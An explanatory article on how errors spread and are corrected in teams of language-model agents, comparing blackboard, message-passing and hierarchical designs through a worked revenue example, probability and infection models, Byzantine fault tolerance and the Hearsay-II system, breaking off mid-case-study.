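# Shared Blackboards and Message Passing: How Errors Spread and Get Corrected in Teams of AI Agents

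## How agent teams share information

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of AI programs that exchange text while working on the same task. One might plan a piece of software while another writes the code and a third tests it. Developers use such teams for programming, research and office work, often because the task involves more material than a single model can handle well at once. The agents have to share what they find, and they can pass on mistakes in the same way. They can share information in three main ways: all agents read and write one common store, agents send each other messages, or a supervisor collects what each agent produces and passes on what the others need. These arrangements differ in how easily one agent's mistake spreads to the rest of the team and how likely the team is to correct it.

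### What an agent knows

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, called its context, and produces text. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that the surrounding software has added. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a request, such as to search the web or run a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

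A model has general knowledge from its training, but its only information about the current task is what its context contains. Nothing else carries over from one call to the next. If another agent found the decisive number ten minutes ago, this agent does not have it unless the number has been added to its context.

Agents can't share everything with one another because context has a maximum length, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up. The software therefore has to shorten what it passes on, so any method of sharing information also determines what each agent will not see. In compaction, a model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary, but a summary that is too short leaves out details that turn out to matter later. An agent that does research for another agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words and word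 fragments) and return only one or two thousand.

### Three architectures

A blackboard is a common store that every agent in a team can read and, under some rule, write to. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt it for language models in a system named LbMAS, which works in rounds. In each round, a language model called the control unit reads the question and the current board and picks the agents to act. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt, and the software adds the agent's output to the board. The rounds continue until a "decider" agent judges that the board holds enough for an answer, or until they reach a set limit, which was four in the experiments. The agents have no memories of their own because the board holds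 the history for all of them.

When an agent posts a fact to a blackboard, every agent that acts afterwards can read it, so the agent that posts it does not have to know which others need it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a research team in which one agent reads academic papers and another covers industry. When the first finds an important researcher, the second can see the name at once and look into that researcher's company.

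In message passing, a sender addresses content to particular receivers, and only they see it. The open-source framework AutoGen is built on this method. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how each agent maintains its own context from the messages it has sent and received. In the code that accompanies Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude*, every agent has its own inbox. An agent that finds a fact has to know, or guess, which other agent needs it. If the fact must go further than the first receiver, that receiver has to pass it on, usually in its own words. An agent that receives content and passes on its own version is a relay. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a typical chain in its experiments, in which a planner instructs a worker, the worker's evidence goes to a verifier, and the verifier reports to the agent that decides.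 The deciding agent learns about the evidence only from the verifier's report.

A hierarchical team has a supervisor that hands out work and collects the results, so most information passes through it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has this structure. The main agent writes the code and sends out subagents, each with a separate context, to search a large codebase or look into side questions. When one subagent finds a fact that another needs, it reports the fact to the supervisor in a summary, and the supervisor passes it on in an instruction. For example, if a subagent checking security finds a flaw in the login system that matters to a subagent assessing the overall design, the supervisor has to recognize the connection and pass the finding along. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs, critical details are often "lost or summarized away".

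A hierarchy is a kind of message passing in which nearly every message goes through one agent. It deserves its own name because that agent decides what all the others learn.

### Four choices behind the labels

Each of these labels combines several decisions that a developer could make separately: which agents can see an item, how long it lasts, which agents may change or delete it, and which agent, if any, checks it.

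Blackboard and message-passing systems can overlap in what they let each agent see. Besides its public board, LbMAS has private spaces where agents that contradict each other can argue before they post a new version. AutoGen passes messages, but it also offers a group chat in which a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to all the other agents, so each agent sees roughly what it would see on a blackboard.

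How long information lasts also varies. A posting in LbMAS stays up until an agent called the cleaner judges it useless or redundant and removes it. A message stays in the receiver's context until compaction removes it. When a subagent in a hierarchy returns its result and ends, everything it read but did not report is lost.

The rule for changing a shared item strongly affects how errors spread and get corrected. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, agents share data in named slots. Most slots follow a last-write-wins rule, according to LangChain's documentation, while others combine values, for example by adding each new one to a list. Under last-write-wins, a new value replaces the old one whether it corrects an error or introduces one. With a list, both versions stay, and each agent that reads the list has to choose between them. In ordinary message passing there is no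 shared item to change, so the sender can only send another message, and the receiver may not give it more weight than the first.

LbMAS has a critic that points out errors on the board and a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions. A blackboard can run without either, and Zhou and colleagues put a verifier into a plain chain. So if a team with a blackboard makes fewer errors than a team without one, the critic may be the reason. Adding a checker does not guarantee that errors are caught, however. According to Anthropic, a verifier told only to judge whether the output is good will "rubber-stamp" it.

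*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) shows how extensively real systems can mix these types. The system is modelled on a software company with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Because messages can change a little at each retelling, as in the children's game of telephone, the agents exchange structured documents instead of chat. They post these to a shared message pool, from which any agent can directly retrieve what it needs. To avoid receiving too much information, each agent subscribes only to the kinds of document that matter for its role. The architect, for example, follows the product manager's requirements and mostly ignores the test reports. An agent starts work only once all the documents it depends on have arrived.

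The agents share a common store but work in a fixed order, producing the requirements first, then the design, the division of tasks, the code and the tests. All five agents can inspect the requirements for mistakes from the start, but the quality-assurance engineer begins only after the design, task list and code have been written. Along the way, the engineer agent runs its code and compares any failures with the requirements and the design. This catches code that departs from the requirements, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

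Researchers disagree on how to classify MetaGPT. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, describe it as a hierarchical workflow with a globally accessible pool and a linear pipeline, which combines all three architectures. In their fault experiments, the pool helped but the pipeline hurt. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, class it as a chain. Han and Zhang distinguish it from a true blackboard because its pool assists with storage, whereas in LbMAS all communication goes through the board. Each description is accurate about a different one of the four choices, or about the order of work, which is separate from them.

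Four other frameworks come up often in the research:

- AutoGen is message passing between pairs of agents and close to a shared board in group chat; Xie and colleagues test it as a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another.
- CAMEL, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), is a dialogue between two agents, one of which assigns tasks while the other carries them out, as *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) explains.
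- LangGraph stores information as a blackboard does, but developers can put a supervisor on top, and Xie and colleagues test it in that form.
- CrewAI appears in the same experiments as a hierarchical team with a manager at the centre.

### Lost information and false information

A team of agents can lose information or spread false information. Information is lost when one agent produces it but another agent that needs it receives it late, incomplete, or not at all. False information is a wrong claim that reaches other agents in readable form. Zhou and colleagues planted both kinds of fault in running teams. In some runs a message never arrived or missed its deadline, and in others it arrived on time with its meaning changed. They also removed required evidence from some messages, a form of lost information that is easy to miss because the receiver can mistake the message for a complete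 one.

Lost information and false claims should be distinguished because they call for different protection. A second route to the same agent is a good defence against loss, because a fact can still arrive if one route fails. It does not help when a claim is false at the source, since both routes deliver the same claim and the receiver may even take the repetition for confirmation.

A lost message is often easier to notice than one with the wrong content, because an agent waiting for a lost message times out, while wrong content sets off no timer. A silent failure occurs when a run continues after a fault without any warning and ends in a wrong result. Lost messages can also cause silent failures if no agent was expecting them. Anthropic gives the example of a message bus, a design in which a router forwards each item to the agents that subscribe to its topic. If the router drops an item,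 the system keeps running but never deals with that item.

For false information one also needs a way to say how far a claim has spread. Counting the agents that have seen it will not do, because an agent may read a claim and reject it. Xie and colleagues count adoption instead. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if its output depends on the claim, so that the conclusion would fall if one removed the claim from the context or reversed it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at step t, then the error coverage of a team of n agents is the average

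S(t) = (s_1(t) + s_2(t) + … + s_n(t)) / n

In a single run, this is the share of agents that have adopted the claim. Researchers estimate it by averaging over repeated runs.

Xie and colleagues also distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the truth as the task defines it, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or go beyond the evidence in the agent's own context, including messages from other agents. An agent that accurately repeats another agent's mistake therefore makes a factuality error but not a faithfulness error.

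### A misread revenue figure

Suppose four agents are writing a report for a client considering entering a market. A filings agent reads a competitor's accounts, and a market agent collects industry statistics. An analyst uses their results to calculate the competitor's market share and make a forecast, and an editor writes the report. The competitor's revenue is $420 million in a $6 billion market, a 7 percent share. The filings agent misreads the revenue as $4.2 billion, so the analyst calculates a 70 percent share.

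The market agent has found a trade ranking that places this competitor fifth. A company with 70 percent of a market can't be fifth in it, so an agent with both the ranking and the wrong revenue in its context has a fair chance of noticing the contradiction. The team's architecture determines whether any agent sees both.

On a blackboard, the two findings appear together almost immediately. The filings agent posts $4.2 billion, the market agent posts the ranking, and every agent that acts after that sees both. Any of them could object, but they could also take the figure at face value, and error coverage could go from one agent in four to all four as soon as each has had a turn. If an agent does object, correcting the entry takes a single write, and in a system like LbMAS every agent sees the corrected entry the next time it acts. But by then the board may also hold the 70 percent share, a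 forecast, and a draft paragraph advising the client to stay away. Those separate entries do not change when the revenue figure does. To find them, the team needs provenance, a record of where each claim came from and what was built on it.

With message passing, the filings agent sends the revenue only to the analyst. The market agent sends the analyst the $6 billion total that the analyst asked for but doesn't share the ranking, so no agent has both the revenue and the ranking. The analyst divides the revenue by the total and tells the editor that the competitor holds 70 percent of the market. On a broad reading of the dependence test, the editor has now adopted an error whose original form it never saw. It can't find the error by checking its sentence against everything it has received, because the sentence matches the wrong figure the analyst sent. Coverage in this team stops at three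 agents out of four, and the fourth is the market agent, the only one with the ranking that would have exposed the mistake. If the filings agent later rereads the accounts and finds its error, the report will stay wrong unless the filings agent tells the analyst, and the analyst redoes the calculation and tells the editor.

In the hierarchical version, the editor is also the supervisor and receives results from both the filings agent and the market agent. Only its context can contain both the revenue and the ranking, and only if the market agent's summary kept the ranking. A short summary of a long search for statistics could easily include the market total but omit the ranking. If the supervisor misses the error, it copies $4.2 billion into the analyst's instructions, where the figure looks like part of the assignment rather than a finding that might be wrong. Correcting the error is more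 orderly than in the chain because the supervisor wrote the instructions and can look up which ones contained the figure. However, it cannot correct a subagent that has already returned its result and ended, so it has to discard the old work and start a new subagent with the right number.

Now suppose that the filings agent reads $420 million correctly and the figure disappears on the way.

In the chain, the message to the analyst fails to arrive. If the analyst is waiting for the message, it can ask again, because the filings agent still has the figure in its own context. If the analyst doesn't wait, it may estimate the revenue from other information and send the editor a false figure that isn't marked as a guess.

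In the hierarchy, the figure is more likely to be left out of a summary. The filings agent may report growth and profit margins but not revenue, and by the time the supervisor notices, that agent may have ended, so another agent has to reread the accounts. Or the supervisor may receive the figure but omit it from the analyst's instructions, leaving the analyst with no way of knowing that anyone found it.

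The blackboard works best here, as long as the figure is posted and stays there. An analyst that overlooks it in one round can find it in the next, and the editor can look it up without going through the analyst. But another agent may overwrite it by putting a different company's revenue in the same last-write-wins slot, or a cleaner may delete it as a duplicate. All four agents then lose the figure at once, and if they keep no memory of their own, the only remaining copy is in the competitor's accounts.

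## What mathematical models predict

Simple probability gives a rough idea of how often a mistake like the one in the revenue example survives, and how that depends on the length of a chain, the number of readers and the chance that an agent notices something wrong. The first two calculations use round probabilities chosen for illustration, not measurements of real agents.

### A chain of relays

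Suppose a true claim passes along a chain, and each relay turns it into a false one with probability p. If no relay ever repairs the damage, the claim is still true after n hops only if every relay passed it on correctly. The probability that it is wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, the claim is wrong 5 percent of the time after one hop, 23 percent after five and 40 percent after ten. From the fourteenth hop on, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

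Now suppose that a relay that receives the false version restores the true one with probability c. If e(n) is the probability that the claim is wrong after n hops, then

e(n+1) = (1 − c) × e(n) + p × (1 − e(n))

The first term covers wrong claims that stay wrong, and the second covers true claims that the next relay spoils. In a long chain, repairs and new errors come to balance, so that c × e = p × (1 − e). Solving for e gives the long-run error:

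p / (p + c)

If each agent in a chain has a 5 percent chance of corrupting a correct claim (p = 0.05) and the same chance of repairing a wrong one (c = 0.05), the claim is wrong half the time in the long run. If c is 0.2, the long-run error rate is 20 percent, and the chain approaches it quickly, reaching 15 percent after five hops and 19 percent after ten. Repair helps most in long chains. After ten hops, it cuts the error rate from 40 percent to 19 percent.

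A claim that is false from the start, like the misread revenue figure, stays false if c is zero. With c = 0.2, it still has a 39 percent chance of being wrong after five hops.

A relay can repair a claim only if it has something to compare the claim with, such as the original document, a second source or general knowledge that rules the claim out. The editor in the revenue example had only the analyst's message, so its c was close to zero. Lost information is even harder to repair. A relay may notice an odd figure, but if an earlier relay left out a caveat, the message contains no trace of it.

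### A board with many readers

On a blackboard, every agent reads the original entry, so the entry can't degrade in the retelling. But if it is wrong, n readers have n chances to adopt it. They also have n chances to catch it. If each reader catches the error with probability q, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.2 and five readers, the chance that at least one reader catches the error is 67 percent, although each reader alone would miss it 80 percent of the time. If the readers take turns and the first to catch the error corrects the entry, an average of 2.7 of the five still adopt it, counting the cases in which nobody catches it.

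This result depends on the readers catching errors independently. If the five readers are copies of one model and miss exactly the same errors, they catch 20 percent of errors, the same as a single reader, and all five adopt the claim in the other 80 percent of cases. In a less extreme and probably more realistic case, half of all errors look right to every copy, and each copy has an independent 40 percent chance of catching any other error. Each reader still catches 20 percent of errors, but five readers catch only 46 percent, and no number of readers can catch more than half.

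Real language models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. On average, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one benchmark and 42 percent on another, both at least about twice the rate expected by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97 percent. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even across developers, so choosing better models doesn't make their errors independent. The study tested how models answer questions, not how they check another agent's work, but a model that would make a given mistake itself is probably less likely to notice it on a blackboard.

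When one agent catches an error, the team still has to act on the objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The vote did worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5 percent, because models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

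The rule for settling disagreements matters just as much in the five-reader calculation. The team fixes 67 percent of errors if a single objection is enough to correct the entry, but 6 percent if three of the five readers have to object. The single-objection rule also puts true entries at risk, since readers sometimes object to those too. If each reader does so 5 percent of the time, five independent readers will challenge 23 percent of the true entries. The figure is the same for five hops in a chain, because in both cases five agents each have one chance to spoil a true claim.

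### Errors that spread like an infection

Xie and colleagues built a fuller model around s_i(t), the probability that agent i has adopted a false claim at step t. In their model the claim spreads like an infection:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

Here δ (delta) is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it by the next round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or learns better from an outside check. The other quantity, f_i(t), is the probability that an agent that has not yet adopted the claim picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads:

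f_i(t) = 1 − the product, over every agent j that i reads, of (1 − β × s_j(t))

β (beta) is the probability that one agent's adopted claim leads one reader to adopt it in a single round. With β = 0.37, a reader has a 37 percent chance of adopting the claim if one of the agents it reads has done so, and an 84 percent chance if four have.

While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies the adoption probabilities by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) in the long run. A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it describes how strongly the network feeds a disturbance back into itself. The error grows if

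βρ(A) > δ

ρ(A) is easy to calculate for small teams. Each agent starts with a number, and in each pass it replaces that number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. In a two-way star, suppose the hub starts with 2 and each of its four workers starts with 1. After one pass the hub has 4 and each worker has 2. Every number has doubled, so ρ(A) = 2. In a full mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four. If they all start with 1, they all have 4 after one pass, so ρ(A) = 4. In a one-way chain of five agents, the first reads nobody, so its number becomes zero after one pass. The second agent's number becomes zero after two passes, and all five are zero after five passes, so ρ(A) = 0.

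Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ by running teams of five agents for five rounds, twenty times for each arrangement. The table gives their fitted values, along with ρ(A) and βρ(A) calculated from the networks they describe.

| Team | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain ("layered") | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
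| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 0.82 |

The star and the mesh easily meet the growth condition. The chain does not, but the tracked item still reached 92 percent of the agents.

The "layered" network is a one-way chain with one agent at each level. The paper's appendix lists only four links, from each agent to the next, so there is no feedback. The fourth arrangement adds each possible return link with a probability of 0.3. A single return link creates a loop between two agents and raises ρ(A) to 1.

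The growth condition concerns the long run, which explains the result for the chain. An error in a chain never returns to the agent that started it. If that agent has any chance of dropping the claim, the error eventually dies out, first in that agent and then further down the chain. But with δ = 0.005, an agent holds a claim for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted only five. A real chain typically runs once, and one pass is enough for an error to reach the final report. If each agent gets one chance to adopt the error, it survives four hops with probability 0.92^4, or 72 percent. A low ρ(A) shows that a team has no loops in which errors can reinforce themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that errors will stay where they start.

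The model is more useful for comparing starting points. With the fitted values, an error that starts with the supervisor at the hub of the star reaches an expected 74 percent of the team after one round, compared with 33 percent for an error that starts with a worker. In the mesh the figure is 49 percent wherever the error starts, so the star initially spreads a supervisor's error more widely than the mesh would and a worker's error less widely.

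The fitted numbers are poor measurements of how agents handle false claims. The tracked item was a random codeword with no bearing on the task, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Agents had no reason to dispute it, so the tiny values of δ are little evidence of how often agents correct mistakes. The model also starts all five agents at the same value, the average coverage in the first observed round, so it ignores where the item entered. Its two parameters were fitted to only four later points on each curve.

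β is supposed to describe how susceptible the agents are, with the network's shape captured separately by A. But it comes out at 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. Perhaps an agent relies more on a message when it is the only one. Whatever the reason, one can't measure β in a chain and use it to predict what a mesh will do.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks with real false claims. The values of δ were again tiny, at most 0.02, but the fit was much looser, with a mean squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points of coverage. CrewAI and LangGraph both count as stars, but their β values were 0.22 and 0.47. Xie and colleagues call the growth condition a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

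More fundamentally, the formula leaves out the board's main advantage, which is that extra readers may correct an error. An agent that has adopted a false claim makes its readers more likely to adopt it, but an agent that has recognized the claim as false has no effect on them. For any fixed β and δ, adding a link can therefore only speed up the error's spread. A reader's objection could enter the model only indirectly, through a higher fitted δ. The model can describe how fast a mesh or a board spreads an error, but it can't show whether the extra readers would have corrected it.

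### Measuring each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every agent has the same β. Its model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), combines measurements of each agent to predict what happens to the team's final output.

The researchers run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a disturbed input, such as a document with a changed date. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores from 0 to 1 how much the input changed and how much the output changed in each of four categories: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources and irrelevant content.

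REPA uses these scores to estimate each agent's input assembly, which is how strongly changes in the source material and in other agents' outputs affect the text the agent receives, and its response, which is how strongly changes in that text affect what the agent writes. Each estimate is a small table of numbers because a change in one category can lead to a change in another. For example, a factual error in the input might produce a hallucination in the output.

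The model predicts the team's behaviour by multiplying these effects along each path through the workflow and adding the results. For example, suppose there is only one category and each agent's input changes exactly as much as the message it receives. If the analyst's output changes half as much as its input, and the editor's changes 0.8 times as much, then a disturbance of size 1 in the analyst's input changes the report by 0.4. If the disturbance also reaches the editor by another route, the model adds that route's contribution.

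REPA treats every call to an agent as a separate step, so three rounds of feedback become a single, longer one-way sequence. In Xie and colleagues' terms, every such sequence has a long-run growth rate of ρ = 0. REPA can still predict that an error reaches the end, because it adds up all the finite paths and doesn't rely on that rate.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six kinds of team: sequential, parallel voting, debate, hierarchical, feedback and mesh. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used REPA to predict which conditions would disturb the final output most on new questions. The rank correlation between prediction and result averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It was 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without using the steps between.

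This is good evidence that the steps in between matter, but REPA's lead may come partly from information about where the error entered. Its formula distinguished cases in which every agent saw the error from cases in which only one did, while the direct regression pooled them. REPA was also much better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its average prediction error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. In a wider test over ten subject areas, its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

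The measurements are another weakness. Yu and colleagues checked their chosen observer against two stronger models, and agreement was good on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but only moderate on hallucinations (0.60). This check did not cover the older scoring method used for the prediction results. Under that method, the observer also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

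The accompanying accuracy results are more relevant to the choice of architecture. When every agent that reads the shared input saw the factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and averaged over the six kinds of team. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The drop also depended on the kind of team. With the 14-billion-parameter model and the error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38 percent to 8 percent in the mesh, but only from 34 percent to 28 percent in the feedback team.

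The difference between the larger and smaller losses shows how much a team benefits when some of its agents have an undamaged source. When one agent saw the error, the others still had the correct text and could outvote or ignore it. When all of them saw it, the correct version was gone from the shared input. A blackboard with one wrong entry lies somewhere in between, since all agents see the error but may also see other entries that contradict it. The larger and smaller losses are therefore not direct estimates of what a team would lose by using a blackboard and message passing, respectively.

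### Agents that tell different stories

In the models so far, every agent that reads an error sees the same version of it. With message passing, a faulty agent can also send different information to different receivers. Computer scientists were studying this problem long before language models existed, because a broken sensor or processor can behave the same way.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem of reaching agreement as a story about an army. A commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to several lieutenants, who can talk to one another only by messenger. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may send anything to anyone. A solution must guarantee that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order. Faults in which a component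 may behave arbitrarily, as the traitors do, are now called Byzantine faults.

With ordinary messages, three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant tells the other lieutenants what it heard and then goes with the majority. This takes 9 messages, while the same method takes 156 for two traitors among seven generals.

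The problem is much easier if the generals sign their messages. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, provided that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anyone can check one. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that it is a traitor.

Lamport and colleagues also showed that two lieutenants who can communicate only through traitors can't be sure of agreeing, even with signed messages. A hierarchical team has the same weakness. If the supervisor gives two workers contradictory information, and the workers have no other connection, no protocol among them can resolve the contradiction.

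A common board largely solves the problem without any protocol, since every agent reads the same entry. Lamport and colleagues discuss an exception for hardware. Processors reading from the same wire can still get different values, because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working clock can give two readers different times if it changes between readings. Similarly, agents sharing a blackboard can interpret a vague entry differently, and in a last-write-wins slot, one agent may read the old value just before another reads the new one.

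More importantly, agents can agree on a wrong value. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution only ensures that all processors use the same input, which may still be meaningless. When the filings agent posts $4.2 billion on the board, every agent gets the same figure, even if it is wrong, and a Byzantine protocol could do no more. For bad inputs, they suggest using several separate devices, such as several radars. The equivalent for language models would be to have several agents read the accounts, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes.

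The proofs also assume that a loyal general follows the algorithm exactly and stays loyal, conditions that language models don't meet. An agent may misapply a voting rule, or it may start out right and be persuaded to repeat a falsehood, so the number of faulty agents can grow during the run. Signatures establish who wrote a message but not whether it is true, and if another agent paraphrases the message when passing it on, the original signature doesn't cover the new wording. The conditions on delivery are easier to meet, since ordinary software can deliver messages intact, label them with their sender and detect when one is missing.

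Experiments confirm that the classical bounds don't guarantee agreement among AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen agents had to settle on a common number, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Larger groups agreed less often even when no agent was faulty, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found failures well inside the theoretically safe range of at least 3B + 1 agents when B are faulty. An algorithm exists that would have worked, but agents following prompts don't reliably carry it out.

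Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven agents in various networks, made as many as six of them "malicious", and found that language-model agents often still reached the right answer. With six malicious agents, the group correctly solved 70 to 90 percent of grade-school maths problems, depending on the network. They present this as exceeding the classical limit, which requires that fewer than one third of the agents be faulty.

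The experiment did not test malicious behaviour. Its "malicious" agents were GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini that played the normal agent, and they received the same kind of prompt. On the maths problems, 63 to 71 percent of the agents' answers were right before any discussion. Even if the one normal agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right more than half the time. The "traditional agents" in the comparison had fixed answers. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

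The test is still useful for studying whether one better-informed agent can correct a weaker majority. The network made a large difference on a second task, in which agents had to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones. The group was right 90 percent of the time with the strong agent at the centre of a star, and 10 percent with a weak agent there. It was right 80 percent of the time when every agent could read every other, and 20 percent in a chain. These results come from ten questions, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that correction depends on whether the better-informed agent can reach the others.

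Zheng and colleagues then designed a vote that gives more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on faulty agents reporting their confidence honestly. The objection is strong against the version that asks agents to state their confidence. A second version estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, which are harder for a deceptive message to change, but it requires access to the model's internals.

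### Building a board out of messages

Blackboards and message passing are more alike in principle than they look. Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev proved in *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems* (1995) that processes communicating only by messages can imitate a shared memory, even if some of them fail.

The basic unit is a register, a slot that one particular process may write to and all may read. In the simpler version of the method, which Attiya and colleagues had already described in 1990, every process keeps its own copy of the register. To write a value, the writer numbers it higher than the last one, sends it to everyone and waits for a majority to confirm it. To read, a process asks everyone for their copy, waits for a majority to answer and takes the value with the highest number. Before using that value, the reader sends it to everyone and waits for a majority to confirm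 that they have it, so that no later reader gets an older one.

This works because any two majorities overlap. Among five processes, any three that confirmed a write and any three that answer a later request share at least one member, which has the new value.

The guarantee holds under specific conditions:

- A majority of the processes keep working and can reach each other.
- A faulty process stops. It never sends a wrong value.
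- The network may delay messages, deliver them out of order or lose those of faulty processes, but it never alters or duplicates them.
- The algorithm that uses the memory relies on registers with a single writer and is "wait-free", meaning that no process has to wait for a slower one to finish its own operation.

The processes don't need synchronized clocks or a limit on how long messages take to arrive. The overhead grows only polynomially with the number of processes.

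For lost information, this result means that a developer who prefers message passing doesn't have to give up the reliability of a board. The single-writer rule would also have prevented one of the accidents in the revenue example, in which another agent overwrote the correct figure with a different company's revenue.

Against false information it offers no protection. The method delivers the latest value to every reader, whether or not it is true.

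Language-model agents break the second and third conditions whenever they act as the processes themselves, because they produce wrong values as well as stopping, and they often reword the messages they relay. A practical solution is to have ordinary database software do the copying and let the agents use the result. The theorem then applies to the storage, but not to what the agents write there or how they interpret it.

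A process that loses contact with the majority can't finish its read or write, but Attiya and colleagues note that it "will never produce erroneous results". A language-model agent that is missing a figure may instead guess it.

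## How the first blackboard systems handled wrong hypotheses

In Hearsay-II, the first blackboard system, programs that read the shared board also corrected errors on it, a process the infection formulas leave out. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the system between 1973 and 1976, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes two sources of error. Speech contains pauses, noise and repetitions, so the sound differs from the sentence the speaker intended. The programs that interpret the sound then add mistakes because they rely on incomplete theories of speech. The designers therefore expected every part of the system to be wrong some of the time.

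### The board and its specialists

The system consisted of about a dozen specialist programs, called knowledge sources, that communicated only through the board. Each entry on the board was a hypothesis, a guess that a particular sound, syllable, word or phrase occurred during one stretch of the recording. The board's levels, from lowest to highest, were acoustic measurements, short segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. One specialist turned segments into possible syllables, another used a pronunciation dictionary to propose words containing those syllables, and another tested whether a sequence of words fitted the grammar.

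Two hypotheses competed if they were at the same level and covered much the same stretch of time, and both could stay on the board. In the revenue example, $4.2 billion and $420 million would both have stayed there until other evidence favoured one of them.

Each hypothesis had a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Whenever a specialist created or changed a hypothesis, a program called RPOL immediately calculated its rating from information on that hypothesis and the hypotheses linked to it. The links connected each phrase to its words and each word to its syllables, so a change to one word could affect every phrase that contained it.

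Rejections also spread along the links. If the system rejected every word that could come before a phrase, or every word that could follow it, it rejected the phrase. If it rejected all the phrases based on a word sequence, it rejected the sequence too, which triggered a specialist to propose new sequences. The revenue team needed provenance links like these.

A scheduler decided which specialist ran next. In *Hearsay-II*, more than 200 tasks were often waiting (Erman and Lesser, 1978). Each came with a description of the hypotheses that had triggered it and the changes it would probably make. The scheduler used these descriptions and the state of the whole board to estimate how much each task would help, then ran the most promising one. It also considered how long the current best hypotheses had gone without becoming part of something larger, so a highly rated guess that led nowhere lost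 priority.

### How a wrong word lost

Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first pass over the sound proposed 90 words for this six-word question. Four were right (ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN), 86 were wrong, and ANY and FEIGENBAUM were missing. From these 90 words, a specialist built four starting points. Two were correct, ARE at the beginning of the recording (rated 97) and AND FELDMAN at the end (rated 90). The other two, EIGHT and SHAW AND MARVIN, were wrong.

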